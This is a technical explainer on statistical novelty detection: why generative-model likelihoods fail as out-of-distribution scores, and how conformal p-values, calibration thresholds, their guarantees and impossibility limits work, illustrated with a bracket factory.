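Researchers had good reason to expect deep generative models to work as scores. As *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) explains, training such a model to give its data high likelihood also brings its distribution closer to the one that produced the data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this expectation in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow, a model that computes an image's density exactly, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Then they gave it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection.

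The house numbers got higher densities than the animals and vehicles. In bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density, new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the total gap is about 3,300 bits, and the density of a typical house number is about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher. A model trained on pictures of clothing also gave higher densities to handwritten digits (1.833 bits per dimension) than to clothing (2.958). Two other kinds of generative model failed in the same way. However, Glow trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 images.

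For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the gap to the means and variances of the two datasets. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) describes the same pattern, in which novel images get higher likelihoods than the training images when they have the same mean but less variance. These novel images are closer to the centre, like the never-seen point in the 1,000-dimensional example.

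*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC below 10% for this pair of datasets. AUROC is the probability that a random novel input scores as more unusual than a random good one. Chance level is 50%, and below that the score tends to rate novel inputs as less unusual than good ones. With such a score, the average conformal p-value of a house-number image would be above 0.9.

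Several papers tried to explain or fix these failures, including Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath's *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021). One fix divides an input's likelihood by its likelihood under a second, background model. Another corrects for how far a general-purpose compressor can shrink the image. *Likelihood regret* measures how much an input's likelihood rises when part of the model is adjusted to fit that input alone. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares these scores using a model trained on pictures of clothing. Some of its AUROC values are below.

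| Novel images | Plain likelihood | Ratio to background model | Complexity correction | Likelihood regret (better version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 | 0.961 |
| House numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 | 0.995 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 | 0.999 |

All three repairs fix the failure on digits, but the first two introduce new failures. The ratio does barely better than chance on house numbers, which plain likelihood detected almost perfectly, and the complexity correction does no better than chance on noise. Likelihood regret does well on every row, though a second version reaches only 0.589 on digits.

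A different repair starts from the geometry. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argue that good inputs belong to the model's *typical set*, where the density is close to its average, and not necessarily where it is highest. A score in this spirit is

$$s(x) = \bigl|\, -\log \hat p(x) - \hat H \,\bigr|$$

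where Ĥ is the average of −log p̂ over the training examples. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the centre now scores 500, while good inputs typically score about 20, so the rule flags it. Yet an input with 31.6 in one measurement and zeros in the other 999 has exactly the typical density, and it scores about zero. The typicality score catches inputs that are too normal and remains blind to strange inputs of average density.

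Later work suggests that the original failure was part of a broader pattern. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for the images to which diffusion models, which many image generators use, give the highest density. It found blurry pictures and, at some settings, cartoons, although the training data contained none. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) finds the same preference for simple images across several kinds of density estimator, even after training on the single image with the lowest density. It also warns that many repairs improve detection but leave the underlying ranking largely intact.

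Density scores work better on features than on pixels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) trained a diffusion model on features from pretrained networks and matched the best existing detectors. It did poorly with features from convolutional networks, a common type for images, so the choice of network matters a great deal. The finding about simple images also covers some density estimates on learned features. The two results are compatible because a score can be biased toward simple inputs and still separate two particular datasets. Before trusting any density score, the factory should try it on a plain grey photograph and one taken with the lens cap on. If these get p-values near 1, the score is still biased toward simple images.

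When no single network detects every kind of change, the factory can combine several. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) converts the scores from different networks into comparable values and keeps the one that marks the photograph as most unusual. That value needs its own calibration, because if five independent checks each flag 5% of sound brackets, 23% of sound brackets will be flagged by at least one check. The simplest way to calibrate it is to treat it as a new score, compute it for every calibration photograph, and rank as usual.

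### What the score should ignore

Suppose the score uses everything in the image file, including the date. Every new photograph has a later date than every calibration photograph, so a score that reacts to dates will rank each new photograph as the most unusual one. The rule will then flag every bracket the factory makes. The mathematics assumes exchangeability, which the date breaks because it always distinguishes the new example from the calibration examples.

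The solution is a score that ignores the date. The photographs can stay as they are, because the guarantee only requires the scores to be exchangeable. Frame counters and serial numbers stamped on the metal cause the same problem, and scratches that build up on the belt cause it more slowly. For card payments, a bank could drop the date but keep the hour, since a purchase at 3 a.m. may well be informative and the same hours recur every day.

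The rule can't detect differences that the score ignores. If the score ignores brightness, the rule won't raise an alarm when a cloud passes the window, but it also won't raise one when a lamp fails. Data from sound brackets can't settle which differences matter, so the factory has to decide, and it can use other kinds of knowledge to do so.

### Using known outliers

If the factory has kept 40 photographs of cracked brackets, it could train an ordinary classifier to tell them from the sound training photographs and use the estimated probability of "cracked" as the score. The guarantee still holds because the calibration set contains only sound brackets. However, Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022) found in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers* that such classifiers can do worse than models trained without outliers, especially when good examples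 greatly outnumber the outliers.

Their method uses both kinds of evidence. It computes the ordinary conformal p-value against the sound brackets, u₀(x). It then splits the known outliers in two, trains a second model on one half, and ranks the input among the other half to get u₁(x), which is low when the input looks unlike the known outliers. With the sign convention used here, the combined score is

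$$s(x) = \frac{u_1(x)}{u_0(x)}$$

If two brackets both have u₀ = 0.04, one that looks much like the known cracked ones, with u₁ = 0.8, scores 20, while one that looks nothing like them, with u₁ = 0.05, scores 1.25. The method also computes this score for every calibration photograph and ranks the new input among them to get the final p-value. Each calibration photograph's u₀ must come from a pool that includes the new input, so that all of them get the same treatment. The usual bound then holds exactly, even if future defects look nothing like the 40 on file. However, an unfamiliar defect needs a lower u₀ to set off the alarm than a familiar one does.

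The known outliers can also help choose a model. Liang and colleagues train several models and keep the one whose median score differs most between the held-out outliers and a pool of the calibration examples and the new input. The choice doesn't depend on the order of the pool, so the guarantee still holds. In their simulations, running every model on the new inputs and keeping the one that flagged the most pushed the false-alarm rate above the intended 10%.

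Choosing this way also guards against scores that point in the wrong direction. In one simulation with 1,000 features, all six one-class models gave the outliers less extreme scores than the good data, so even the best model picked in hindsight had essentially no power. The integrative method uses the known outliers to detect that the scores are reversed, then flips their sign.

They tested the method on photographs of ten animal species, with hamsters and guinea pigs as the good data and the other eight species as outliers. A pretrained network turned each photograph into features, which they reduced to 512 numbers. Each test set had 1,000 good images and 1,000 outliers. They varied the number of known outliers available from 10 to 1,000 and averaged the results over 100 random splits. They compared the method with the best of six one-class models and the best of six ordinary classifiers,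 both chosen in hindsight, which a real user could not do. One-class models did relatively well when known outliers were few, and classifiers did well when they were plentiful. The integrative method often came close to the better of the two and sometimes beat both. On two medical datasets, however, the best classifier detected more outliers than the integrative method.

Known outliers are therefore worth using, but they don't replace a model of the good data. If the factory trained its score only on cracks, the score might well fail to flag the glove.

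### Using learned transformations

Even without any outliers, engineers usually know something about how good inputs behave. If someone turns a photograph of a bracket on its side, a network that knows brackets can tell. Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2022), in *iDECODe*, build a score from this. They train a network M on the good images to recognise which transformation, such as a rotation, someone has applied to an image. The hope is that it will do this badly on unfamiliar images. For a new input, they apply n random transformations g₁, …, gₙ and add up the network's errors:

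$$s(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} L\bigl(M(g_j(x)),\, g_j\bigr)$$

where L measures how far the network's answer is from the transformation actually applied. A novel image might pass for a good one under a single transformation by luck, but it is less likely to do so under several. Each calibration image gets its own independent random draw, so its score and the new input's are exchangeable and the bound on false alarms holds.

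With CIFAR-10 as the good data and a threshold that flags 10% of good images, the test caught 84% of the house numbers using one transformation, 94% using five and 97% using twenty. This is a clear improvement on Glow, which had failed to flag house numbers as unusual. CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other objects, was much harder. The test caught 44% of its images using one transformation and 51% using twenty, about the same as flagging images on which an ordinary classifier has low confidence.

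Another test used each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn as the good data and treated the other nine as novel. The average AUROC was 91% with five transformations, compared with 59% for a one-class support vector machine and 65% for Deep SVDD. On sound recordings, where the transformations masked stretches of time or bands of frequency, the AUROC was only about 60% even with twenty transformations.

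The error measure also matters. Kaur and colleagues consider a version that checks whether a classifier's answer stays the same after a transformation. They warn that the KL divergence, a common measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, can be low for a novel image simply because the classifier's answers are equally uncertain before and after. The transformation also has to change the good inputs in a way the network can recognise. Rotation suits brackets but would be useless for plain round washers, which look the same at every angle.

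## Setting the threshold and what the guarantee promises

Once the factory has fixed its score, setting the threshold takes a few lines of code. It scores the n calibration photographs, multiplies n + 1 by α, and rounds down to a whole number ℓ:

$$\ell = \lfloor (n+1)\,\alpha \rfloor$$

The threshold is the ℓ-th largest calibration score, and the rule flags any input that scores strictly above it. This is equivalent to flagging inputs with a p-value at or below α, because an input's p-value is that low exactly when at most ℓ − 1 calibration scores are at least as high as the input's. The factory can therefore store only the threshold and discard the sorted list, unless it also wants to report p-values.

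### An example with 19 scores

Suppose the factory has only 19 calibration photographs, with these scores:

1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.0, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6, 2.7, 3.0, 3.1, 3.3, 3.6, 3.8, 4.1, 4.4, 4.9, 5.2, 6.1, 7.8

At α = 10%, ℓ is 20 × 0.1 = 2, so the threshold is the second largest score, 6.1. The rule flags a new bracket that scores 7.4, because only one calibration score is at least that high and the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. A bracket that scores 5.5 or exactly 6.1 passes, because two calibration scores are at least that high and the p-value is 3/20.

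Papers and software often count up from the smallest score instead. Angelopoulos and Bates take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is the 18th smallest of 19, which is again 6.1.

With 20 calibration scores and α set to 10%, the conformal rule uses the second largest score as the threshold, which gives a false-alarm rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. A more obvious method would be to pick the score that 10% of the calibration scores exceed. That is the third largest, and a new sound bracket's score exceeds it with probability 3/21, or 14.3%. John Cherian shows in *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?* that with n calibration scores, this shortcut's false-alarm rate exceeds α by (1 − α)/(n + 1) on average. The excess is 4.3 percentage points with 20 scores and less than a tenth of a point with 1,000.

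### Why the bound holds

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calls the result "almost obvious", and the proof is short. Put the new bracket together with the 19 calibration brackets. The factory fitted its scoring model beforehand on other photographs, so the model acts as a fixed formula, and applying a fixed formula to 20 exchangeable photographs gives 20 exchangeable scores. If no two scores are equal, a sound new bracket is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the sorted list. The rule flags it only if it comes first or second, which has probability 2/20. In general,

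$$P(\text{a sound input is flagged}) = \frac{\ell}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Rounding down loses less than one whole place, so the probability is also above α − 1/(n + 1).

The proof works for a distribution of any shape and doesn't require independence. If the factory draws 20 brackets at random without replacement from a finished batch of 500, the draws are not independent, because each one changes what is left. They are still exchangeable, so the bound holds.

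In the tutorial *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction*, Rina Foygel Barber explains that exchangeability fails in a time series whose values depend on one another, even if the series' overall behaviour never changes. If scores drift slowly up and down during the day, the latest score can be the highest or lowest of the last 20 more often than a score from the middle of those 20. A bracket photographed right after the calibration set could then set off the alarm too often.

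### When scores tie

Scores sometimes tie in practice, for example when the score is a count of suspicious marks or the output of a network that often reaches its maximum of 1.0. The proof then needs one more step.

We call a bracket extreme if at most ℓ − 1 of the other 19 score at least as high, which is exactly when the rule would flag it. At most ℓ brackets can be extreme, because all the other extreme brackets score at least as high as the lowest-scoring one, so there are at most ℓ − 1 others. The new bracket is equally likely to be any of the 20, so the rule flags it with probability at most ℓ/20. Ties can therefore lower the false-alarm rate but never raise it above α.

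They can ruin detection, though. If four of the 19 calibration photographs score the maximum of 1.0, the second largest score is also 1.0. No new photograph can exceed that, so the rule will accept all of them, whether they show a bracket or a glove.

One remedy is to break ties with a random number attached to each score, including the new one. This restores a false-alarm rate of exactly ℓ/(n + 1), but the same photograph may pass on one run and fail on the next. Angelopoulos and Bates say that practitioners usually skip this step. It is probably better to use a finer score, such as the network's output before the final step squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1.

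A small coding mistake can break the guarantee when scores tie. Suppose a fifth of all sound brackets score 1.0 and the threshold is also 1.0. If the code flags scores equal to the threshold as well as those above it, the factory will flag a fifth of its sound brackets, whatever α it chose.

### One factory has one calibration set

The bound is a marginal guarantee, so the 10% is an average over calibration sets as well as over brackets. If many factories made the same brackets and used the same score, but each drew its own 19 calibration photographs, sound brackets would set off the alarm 10% of the time on average across the factories. A factory whose photographs happened to include no unusual ones would have too low a threshold and would flag too many sound brackets until it recalibrated. About 8% of the factories would flag more than 20% of their sound brackets, and about a quarter would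 flag fewer than 5%.

Bates and colleagues illustrate this problem with a company that has bought one expensive dataset of clean examples. A marginal guarantee describes how the method performs across users with different datasets, but the company wants to know how the detector built from its one dataset will behave.

The spread has an exact formula. Replace each calibration score with the share of all sound brackets that would score higher. If scores don't tie, these shares are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The false-alarm rate of the finished rule, R, is the share of sound brackets that score above the ℓ-th largest calibration score, so it is the ℓ-th smallest of the n random numbers. That quantity follows a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1:

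$$R \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell)$$

Bates and colleagues take this result from Vovk. Its mean is ℓ/(n + 1), which is the marginal guarantee again. The chance that R exceeds some rate t is

$$P(R > t) = \sum_{j=0}^{\ell-1} \binom{n}{j}\, t^{\,j} (1-t)^{n-j}$$

because R exceeds t only when fewer than ℓ of the n calibration brackets come from the most unusual share t of production. Neither formula depends on the brackets or on the score. They do require the calibration examples to be independent draws, which is more than exchangeability.

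With n = 100 and α = 10%, ℓ is 10, and the false-alarm rate exceeds 15% for about 5.5% of calibration sets. With 1,600 photographs and the same α, the chance of exceeding even 12% is below 1%. The false-alarm rate is harder to control at stricter levels. At α = 1%, a factory with 1,600 photographs still has about a 3% chance of a rate above 1.5%, which is 1.5 times its target. Bates and colleagues explain that the relative spread is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα). The relative spread therefore depends on how many calibration scores lie near or above the threshold, and at a strict level there are few of those even in a large set.

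Cherian uses the same distribution to assess how much the exact guarantee matters. With 100 photographs and α = 10%, replacing the shortcut with the conformal rule lowers the average false-alarm rate from 10.9% to 9.9%. This one-point correction is smaller than the sampling error, which typically moves the rate by about three points either way. As n grows, the correction shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Cherian concedes that sampling error dominates the correction, and suggests describing the method as removing the bias from an estimated cutoff.

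According to Cherian, the correction matters most for extreme cutoffs and small calibration sets. Checks for unfamiliar inputs often involve both. At α = 1% with 100 calibration photographs, the false-alarm rate averages 2.0% for the shortcut and 1.0% for the conformal rule.

### A threshold for the calibration set in hand

The factory can protect itself against an unlucky calibration set by using a higher threshold. It chooses a confidence 1 − δ, say 95%, and takes the largest ℓ for which

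$$\sum_{j=0}^{\ell-1} \binom{n}{j}\, \alpha^{\,j} (1-\alpha)^{n-j} \le \delta$$

The left side is the chance that the false-alarm rate exceeds α. Keeping it at or below δ gives a calibration-conditional guarantee. Vovk's proof also covers tied scores.

With ℓ = 1, the threshold is the highest calibration score and the left side is (1 − α)ⁿ. For α = 1% and δ = 5%, 0.99ⁿ must be at most 0.05, so the factory needs at least 299 photographs. With fewer, even the highest score is too low a threshold to give 95% confidence. With 1,000 photographs, the factory can use ℓ = 5. The table compares the two ways of setting ℓ at the 1% level.

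| Calibration photographs | Ordinary ℓ | Chance that the ordinary threshold gives a rate above 1% | ℓ for 95% confidence | Average false-alarm rate with that ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 37% | none | none |
| 299 | 3 | 42% | 1 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 46% | 5 | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 49% | 84 | 0.84% |

A larger calibration set makes the ordinary threshold's overshoot smaller but no less likely, because the false-alarm rate still averages about 1% and lands above that nearly half the time. The stricter rule misses some cracked brackets that the ordinary threshold would catch, because with 1,000 photographs its false-alarm rate averages only half of the 1% the factory allows.

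Vovk also gives a simpler formula, which guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most α if the factory runs the ordinary procedure at level

$$\alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For α = 1% and δ = 5%, this level is negative until n reaches nearly 15,000, while the exact sum needs only 299 photographs. Vovk calls the simple version "somewhat crude". Any statistics package can compute the exact sum, so there is little reason to use the simple version for small α.

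The same arithmetic works for a threshold chosen by eye. If that threshold flags 4 of 1,000 fresh photographs of sound brackets, the factory can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.9%. Vovk notes that the two calculations are close. With ℓ = 5 and no ties, exactly four calibration photographs score above the conformal threshold, so the conformal rule in effect sets the threshold at a value that would pass this test.

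The 95% still refers to many factories. Of those that follow this recipe, at least 95% will have a false-alarm rate of 1% or less. A factory can't tell from its calibration photographs alone whether it is one of the rest, but it could find out by testing on more sound brackets.

The data-splitting method has a clear advantage here over leave-one-out and similar methods, which use every example for both training and calibration. In *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, Bian and Barber (2022) knew of no comparable finite-sample result for any other distribution-free method. *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives new arguments that the split method comes close to its target with high probability for the particular data in hand.

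### Protecting every threshold at once

The stricter ℓ covers only one threshold, which the factory must choose in advance. Engineers often want to report a p-value for each bracket, try several levels before choosing one, or feed the p-values into a procedure for testing many inputs together. For these uses, Bates and colleagues correct the p-values so that they are valid at all levels simultaneously.

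Their method starts from the same n random numbers between 0 and 1, now sorted from smallest to largest as U₍₁₎, …, U₍ₙ₎. The i-th of these is the share of sound brackets that would get a p-value of i/(n + 1) or less. Ideally it would equal i/(n + 1), but it may be higher for an unlucky calibration set. Bates and colleagues look for a rising sequence of ceilings b₁, …, bₙ such that

$$P\bigl(U_{(1)} \le b_1,\; \dots,\; U_{(n)} \le b_n\bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

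and then replace each p-value of i/(n + 1) with bᵢ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the factory has a calibration set for which every ceiling holds. The share of sound brackets with a corrected p-value at or below any level is then no more than that level.

Many sequences satisfy the condition, and the aim is to keep the first few ceilings low, because small p-values are the ones that set off alarms. A standard inequality for the whole distribution (known as DKWM, after its authors' initials) adds the same amount to every p-value. For n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, that amount is about 0.039, so no input could ever be flagged at the 1% level. Bates and colleagues use a generalized form of the Simes inequality instead:

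$$b_{n+1-i} = 1 - \delta^{1/k} \left( \frac{i(i-1)\cdots(i-k+1)}{n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)} \right)^{1/k}, \qquad k = n/2$$

This raises large p-values to 1, which doesn't matter, and changes low ones less. For the same n and δ, the lowest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 rises to 0.0377.

They offer two refinements. One uses a large-sample approximation, which gives a lowest p-value of 0.0041 and is tighter across the middle of the range, but its guarantee is only approximate at any finite n. The other uses the lower of the two ceilings at each point, then adjusts the result by simulation until the joint guarantee holds. For 10,000 calibration points, the simulation takes a few seconds on a personal computer.

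At a level of 2.5%, with 1,000 photographs and δ = 10%, the ordinary threshold is the 25th largest calibration score. The guarantee for one fixed threshold requires the 19th largest, and the Simes correction requires the 15th. A factory that chooses its level in advance and keeps to it should use the 19th largest, since that lower threshold detects more than the Simes threshold.

### The bracket on the belt now

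All of these guarantees still average over sound brackets, but a user may care only about the current one. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) illustrate the problem in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* with a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25. Vovk gives a similar example of a method that errs for 10% of men and no women, and remarks that both groups could object to calling its error rate 5%.

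Suppose a tenth of the factory's sound brackets come from an old mould that leaves a rough surface, and the rule flags half of these and none of the others. The overall false-alarm rate is 5%, as promised, but a customer who orders only old-mould brackets will have half of the sound ones held back. If the factory knows about the moulds, it can calibrate separately for each one. But meeting the objection in full would require a bound that holds for every individual input, including those from groups nobody has thought of.

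### Why nobody can guarantee it for every input

No useful rule can offer such a bound without assumptions about the distribution. For a check on inputs, the argument is quite short.

Suppose a rule guaranteed that, whatever the distribution of the good data, it would flag each good input x with probability at most α over the draw of the known-good data. Now consider a novel object, such as a glove in a factory whose good data contain no gloves. Imagine a second factory that is identical except that one item in a billion is a glove, and gloves there count as good. The rule can flag a glove in the second factory with probability at most α. But a few thousand photographs from either factory will almost certainly show no gloves, so the data can't distinguish the two factories. The rule must therefore flag a glove with almost the same probability in the first factory.

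In symbols, let ε be the share of gloves in the second factory and N the total number of known-good examples, including those used for training. The chance that none of the N examples is a glove is (1 − ε)ᴺ, and it follows that in the first factory

$$P(\text{the rule flags a glove}) \le \frac{\alpha}{(1-\varepsilon)^N}$$

Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the chance of flagging the glove, or any other novel input, is at most α. The rule therefore detects novel inputs no better than flagging inputs at random with probability α.

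The published theorems concern predictions, and their proofs also rely on distributions too similar to distinguish from the data. Vovk proved one version by adapting a lemma from *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012). Suppose a method guarantees coverage of 1 − α for each individual input, whatever the distribution. When it predicts a number, its prediction set must be infinitely wide with probability at least 1 − α. When it predicts a class, the set must include each possible label with probability at least 1 − α, however implausible the label. With 1,000 classes and α = 10%, the set would contain at least 900 labels on average.

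These results do not apply to inputs that have a positive probability of recurring exactly. A form with three tick boxes, for example, can be filled in only eight ways, so a method can calibrate on earlier forms filled in the same way. Photographs never repeat like this. Assumptions about the distribution can also help. Vovk cites work that achieves non-trivial guarantees for each input under a linear model with normally distributed errors. Barber and colleagues explain that, without assuming some smoothness, one cannot use the data to rule out a sudden jump exactly at the input in question.

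Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, that the error rate stay below α in every group that makes up at least a share g of the population. Running the ordinary method at level αg always satisfies it. If the factory wants at most 5% false alarms in every group that contains at least 10% of its sound brackets, it can set the level to 0.5%. However, lowering the level this far can make the test miss many more defective brackets. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do essentially better, judged by the average length of its prediction intervals.

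Suppose the rule flags brackets using a threshold on a score, and let r be the share of sound brackets it flags. A group containing all of these, plus enough unflagged brackets to make up 10% of production, has a false-alarm rate of r/0.1. That rate is at most 5% only if r is at most 0.5%.

A patient wants the doctor's ranges to be right for similar patients, not for an arbitrary tenth of the population, and the impossibility results leave some room for that kind of guarantee. Barber and colleagues give a modified split method that works for restricted collections of groups, such as all patients within some distance of a given one, and show that how much wider the ranges must be depends on how rich the collection is. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists several later compromises, including a method by Zhang and Candès that assumes the scores come from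 a mixture of distributions.

### What an average guarantee is worth

Jessica Hullman, who studies how people use uncertain predictions to make decisions, wrote in *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?* that conformal prediction at first seemed "almost too good to be true". She was puzzled that the method placed no formal requirements on the score, even though its usefulness depended heavily on which score was chosen.

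Anastasios Angelopoulos replied in the comments that the guarantee holds only on average, and that a method may make all its errors in one part of the input space. He gave an example of a valid but useless method, which outputs every possible label with probability 1 − α and no labels otherwise. He defended conformal prediction by arguing that people already deploy deep-learning models with no finite-sample guarantee. A conformal method keeps whatever is informative in the model's own uncertainty estimates and adds what he called an "insurance policy" in case those estimates are wrong.

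For a check on inputs, that policy covers only false alarms, as another commenter on the post pointed out.

In early 2024, Ben Recht published a series of blog posts criticizing conformal prediction, and Hullman responded to them in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024). Recht argued that marginal guarantees are often not very useful, and that acting on predictions tends to change the distribution and break exchangeability. He also argued that when people can correct a bad decision later, it hardly matters whether the prediction came with a valid range. Hullman accepted these limitations but disagreed with his conclusion. She replied that no method captures all of the uncertainty, so a method's value depends on the particular decision and on what people would use instead. In *conformal prediction and people* (2024), she considers when a range with a misleading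 guarantee might still be better than no range.

A commenter on Hullman's post described a pre-registered randomized trial in which people were more accurate with conformal label sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. The guarantee alone therefore can't explain the difference. Conformal sets probably helped more because they are larger for harder cases and smaller for easier ones, and how well they adjust depends on the score. This fits Cherian's view that the method's real contribution lies in the score and the data split.

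Hullman also collected misreadings of the guarantee from medical papers in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024). A *Nature Medicine* commentary, for example, presented conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty", which the impossibility results rule out in the strict sense. She objected equally to authors who dismiss the whole field because its simplest version guarantees only marginal coverage, when other versions offer guarantees for classes or groups. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) still described the relationship between coverage guarantees and decision makers' goals as murky.

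For the factory, the average false-alarm rate is mostly what matters. If it makes 10,000 sound brackets a day and the rate is 1%, inspectors will have to clear about 100 of them each day, and it matters little which ones. The factory still needs the calibration-conditional guarantee, because an unlucky calibration set would overload the inspectors every day.

A bank's customer is closer to Barber's patient. Someone with rare but honest spending habits may have a card declined repeatedly even when the bank's overall false-alarm rate is exactly 1%. The bank can calibrate separately for the groups it can name, but some customers will always fit none of them. For them, a quick way to confirm a payment probably helps more than a lower α, and Recht's point about correcting mistakes seems right here.

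## Sorting inputs into known classes or none of them

So far, the factory compares every new photograph with one pool of sound brackets, and a separate classifier works out the size. If it calibrates each size separately, one procedure can do both jobs. For each size k, the factory keeps a calibration set of nₖ brackets and a score sₖ that measures how unusual a photograph looks for a bracket of that size. A new photograph x then gets one p-value per size:

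$$p_k(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{\, i : y_i = k,\; s_k(x_i) \ge s_k(x) \,\}}{n_k + 1}$$

where yᵢ is the size of calibration bracket i. The answer is the set C(x) of all sizes whose p-value exceeds α.

Suppose α is 5%. A photograph with p-values of 0.40 for small, 0.03 for medium and 0.002 for large gets the answer {small}. One with p-values of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.004 gets an empty set. It would be unusual for a bracket of any known size, so the factory treats it as novel. A photograph with p-values of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.002 gets {small, medium}, because it fits both sizes and the factory can't tell which is right.

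### The guarantee within each class

A sound medium bracket is exchangeable with the medium calibration brackets, so the ranking argument for the single check also works within that size. Its p-value for "medium" is at or below α with probability at most α, which gives

$$P(k \in C(X) \mid Y = k) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

for every size k. The set can be empty only if it has lost the true size, so a member of a known class gets an empty set with probability at most α.

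The factory runs three tests per photograph but doesn't have to correct for multiple testing, because only one of the three p-values is for the bracket's true size. But gloves are harder to detect, because a glove must fail all three tests to be flagged. If the score for large brackets were random noise, at least 95% of gloves would get an answer that includes "large", however good the other two scores were.

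Because the bound holds within each size, it still holds when the mix of sizes changes. A single threshold for all sizes doesn't guarantee this. It might flag 1% of small brackets, 1% of medium ones and 13% of large ones, which averages 5% if the factory makes equal numbers of each. If 90% of the brackets were large one week, the overall rate would rise to nearly 12%.

*Conformalized Semi-supervised Random Forest for Classification and Abnormality Detection* (Han, Xu and Guan, 2023) reports an example of this with handwritten digits. A method that calibrated all the digits together at the 5% level excluded the true label 4.7% of the time when the digit proportions matched the training data, and 17.1% of the time after the proportions changed. A randomized version of the same method stayed below 5%, so pooling doesn't always fail, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

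### Calibrating other groups separately

Calibrating each size separately is an example of the group-by-group calibration described earlier, which also works for moulds, shifts or cameras. Vovk and colleagues named this method *Mondrian* conformal prediction, after the painter who divided his canvases into rectangles. If the factory knows which mould made a bracket, it needs only one p-value, but when it doesn't know the group, as with size, it computes a p-value for each possible group.

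Chemists use the method because most compounds do not bind to a given protein, so one class greatly outnumbers the other. *Predicting Off-Target Binding Profiles With Confidence Using Conformal Prediction* cites earlier findings that treating each class separately works very well on such data without resampling.

The drawback is that each group needs its own calibration data, with at least 19 examples at the 5% level. If the factory separates three sizes, two moulds and two shifts, it has 12 groups and needs at least 228 examples, or 1,188 at the 1% level.

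Those are minimums, and thresholds set from small groups are also unreliable. With 100 calibration photographs in a group and α at 5%, there is a 2.4% chance that the group's actual false-alarm rate exceeds 10%. With 12 such groups, the chance that at least one exceeds 10% is about 25%.

A rare class can also disable the novelty alarm. Suppose the factory adds an extra-large size but has only ten calibration photographs of it. The lowest possible p-value for that size is 1/11, or 9%, so at the 5% level every set will include "extra-large" and none will be empty. Until it has more photographs, the factory could merge extra-large with large for calibration, but the guarantee would then hold only on average over the merged group. It could also leave the new size out and send all extra-large brackets to an inspector.

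### Fit to the class, not confidence in it

An empty set indicates novelty only if the score measures how well an input fits a class. Most classifiers estimate p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. The quantity needed here is p(x|y), which measures how common such an input is within a class. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\, p(y)}{p(x)}$$

Dividing by p(x) removes the information about how common inputs like x are. If x is extremely rare in every class but less rare in one of them, p(y|x) can still be close to 1 for that class.

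For example, take two equally common classes of numbers, both with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −3 and 3. The probability that x belongs to the class at 3 is

$$p(y = 3 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-6x}}$$

At x = 20, this differs from 1 by less than one part in 10⁵², even though 20 is 17 standard deviations from the nearer centre. The classifier assigns the class a higher probability at 20 than at 3, the most typical member of the class.

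Calibration cannot correct this. If the score is one minus the classifier's probability, an input of 20 scores lower than almost every calibration example, so its p-value for the class at 3 is about 1. With a large calibration set and α at 5%, this score accepts every input above about 1.36 into that class. A score based on distance from the centre accepts only inputs between about 1.04 and 4.96, so the prediction set for 20 is empty.

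Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018) point out in *Cautious Deep Learning* that prediction sets based on p(y|x) are most likely to be empty where all the classes are equally probable, which is where a set ought to list them all.

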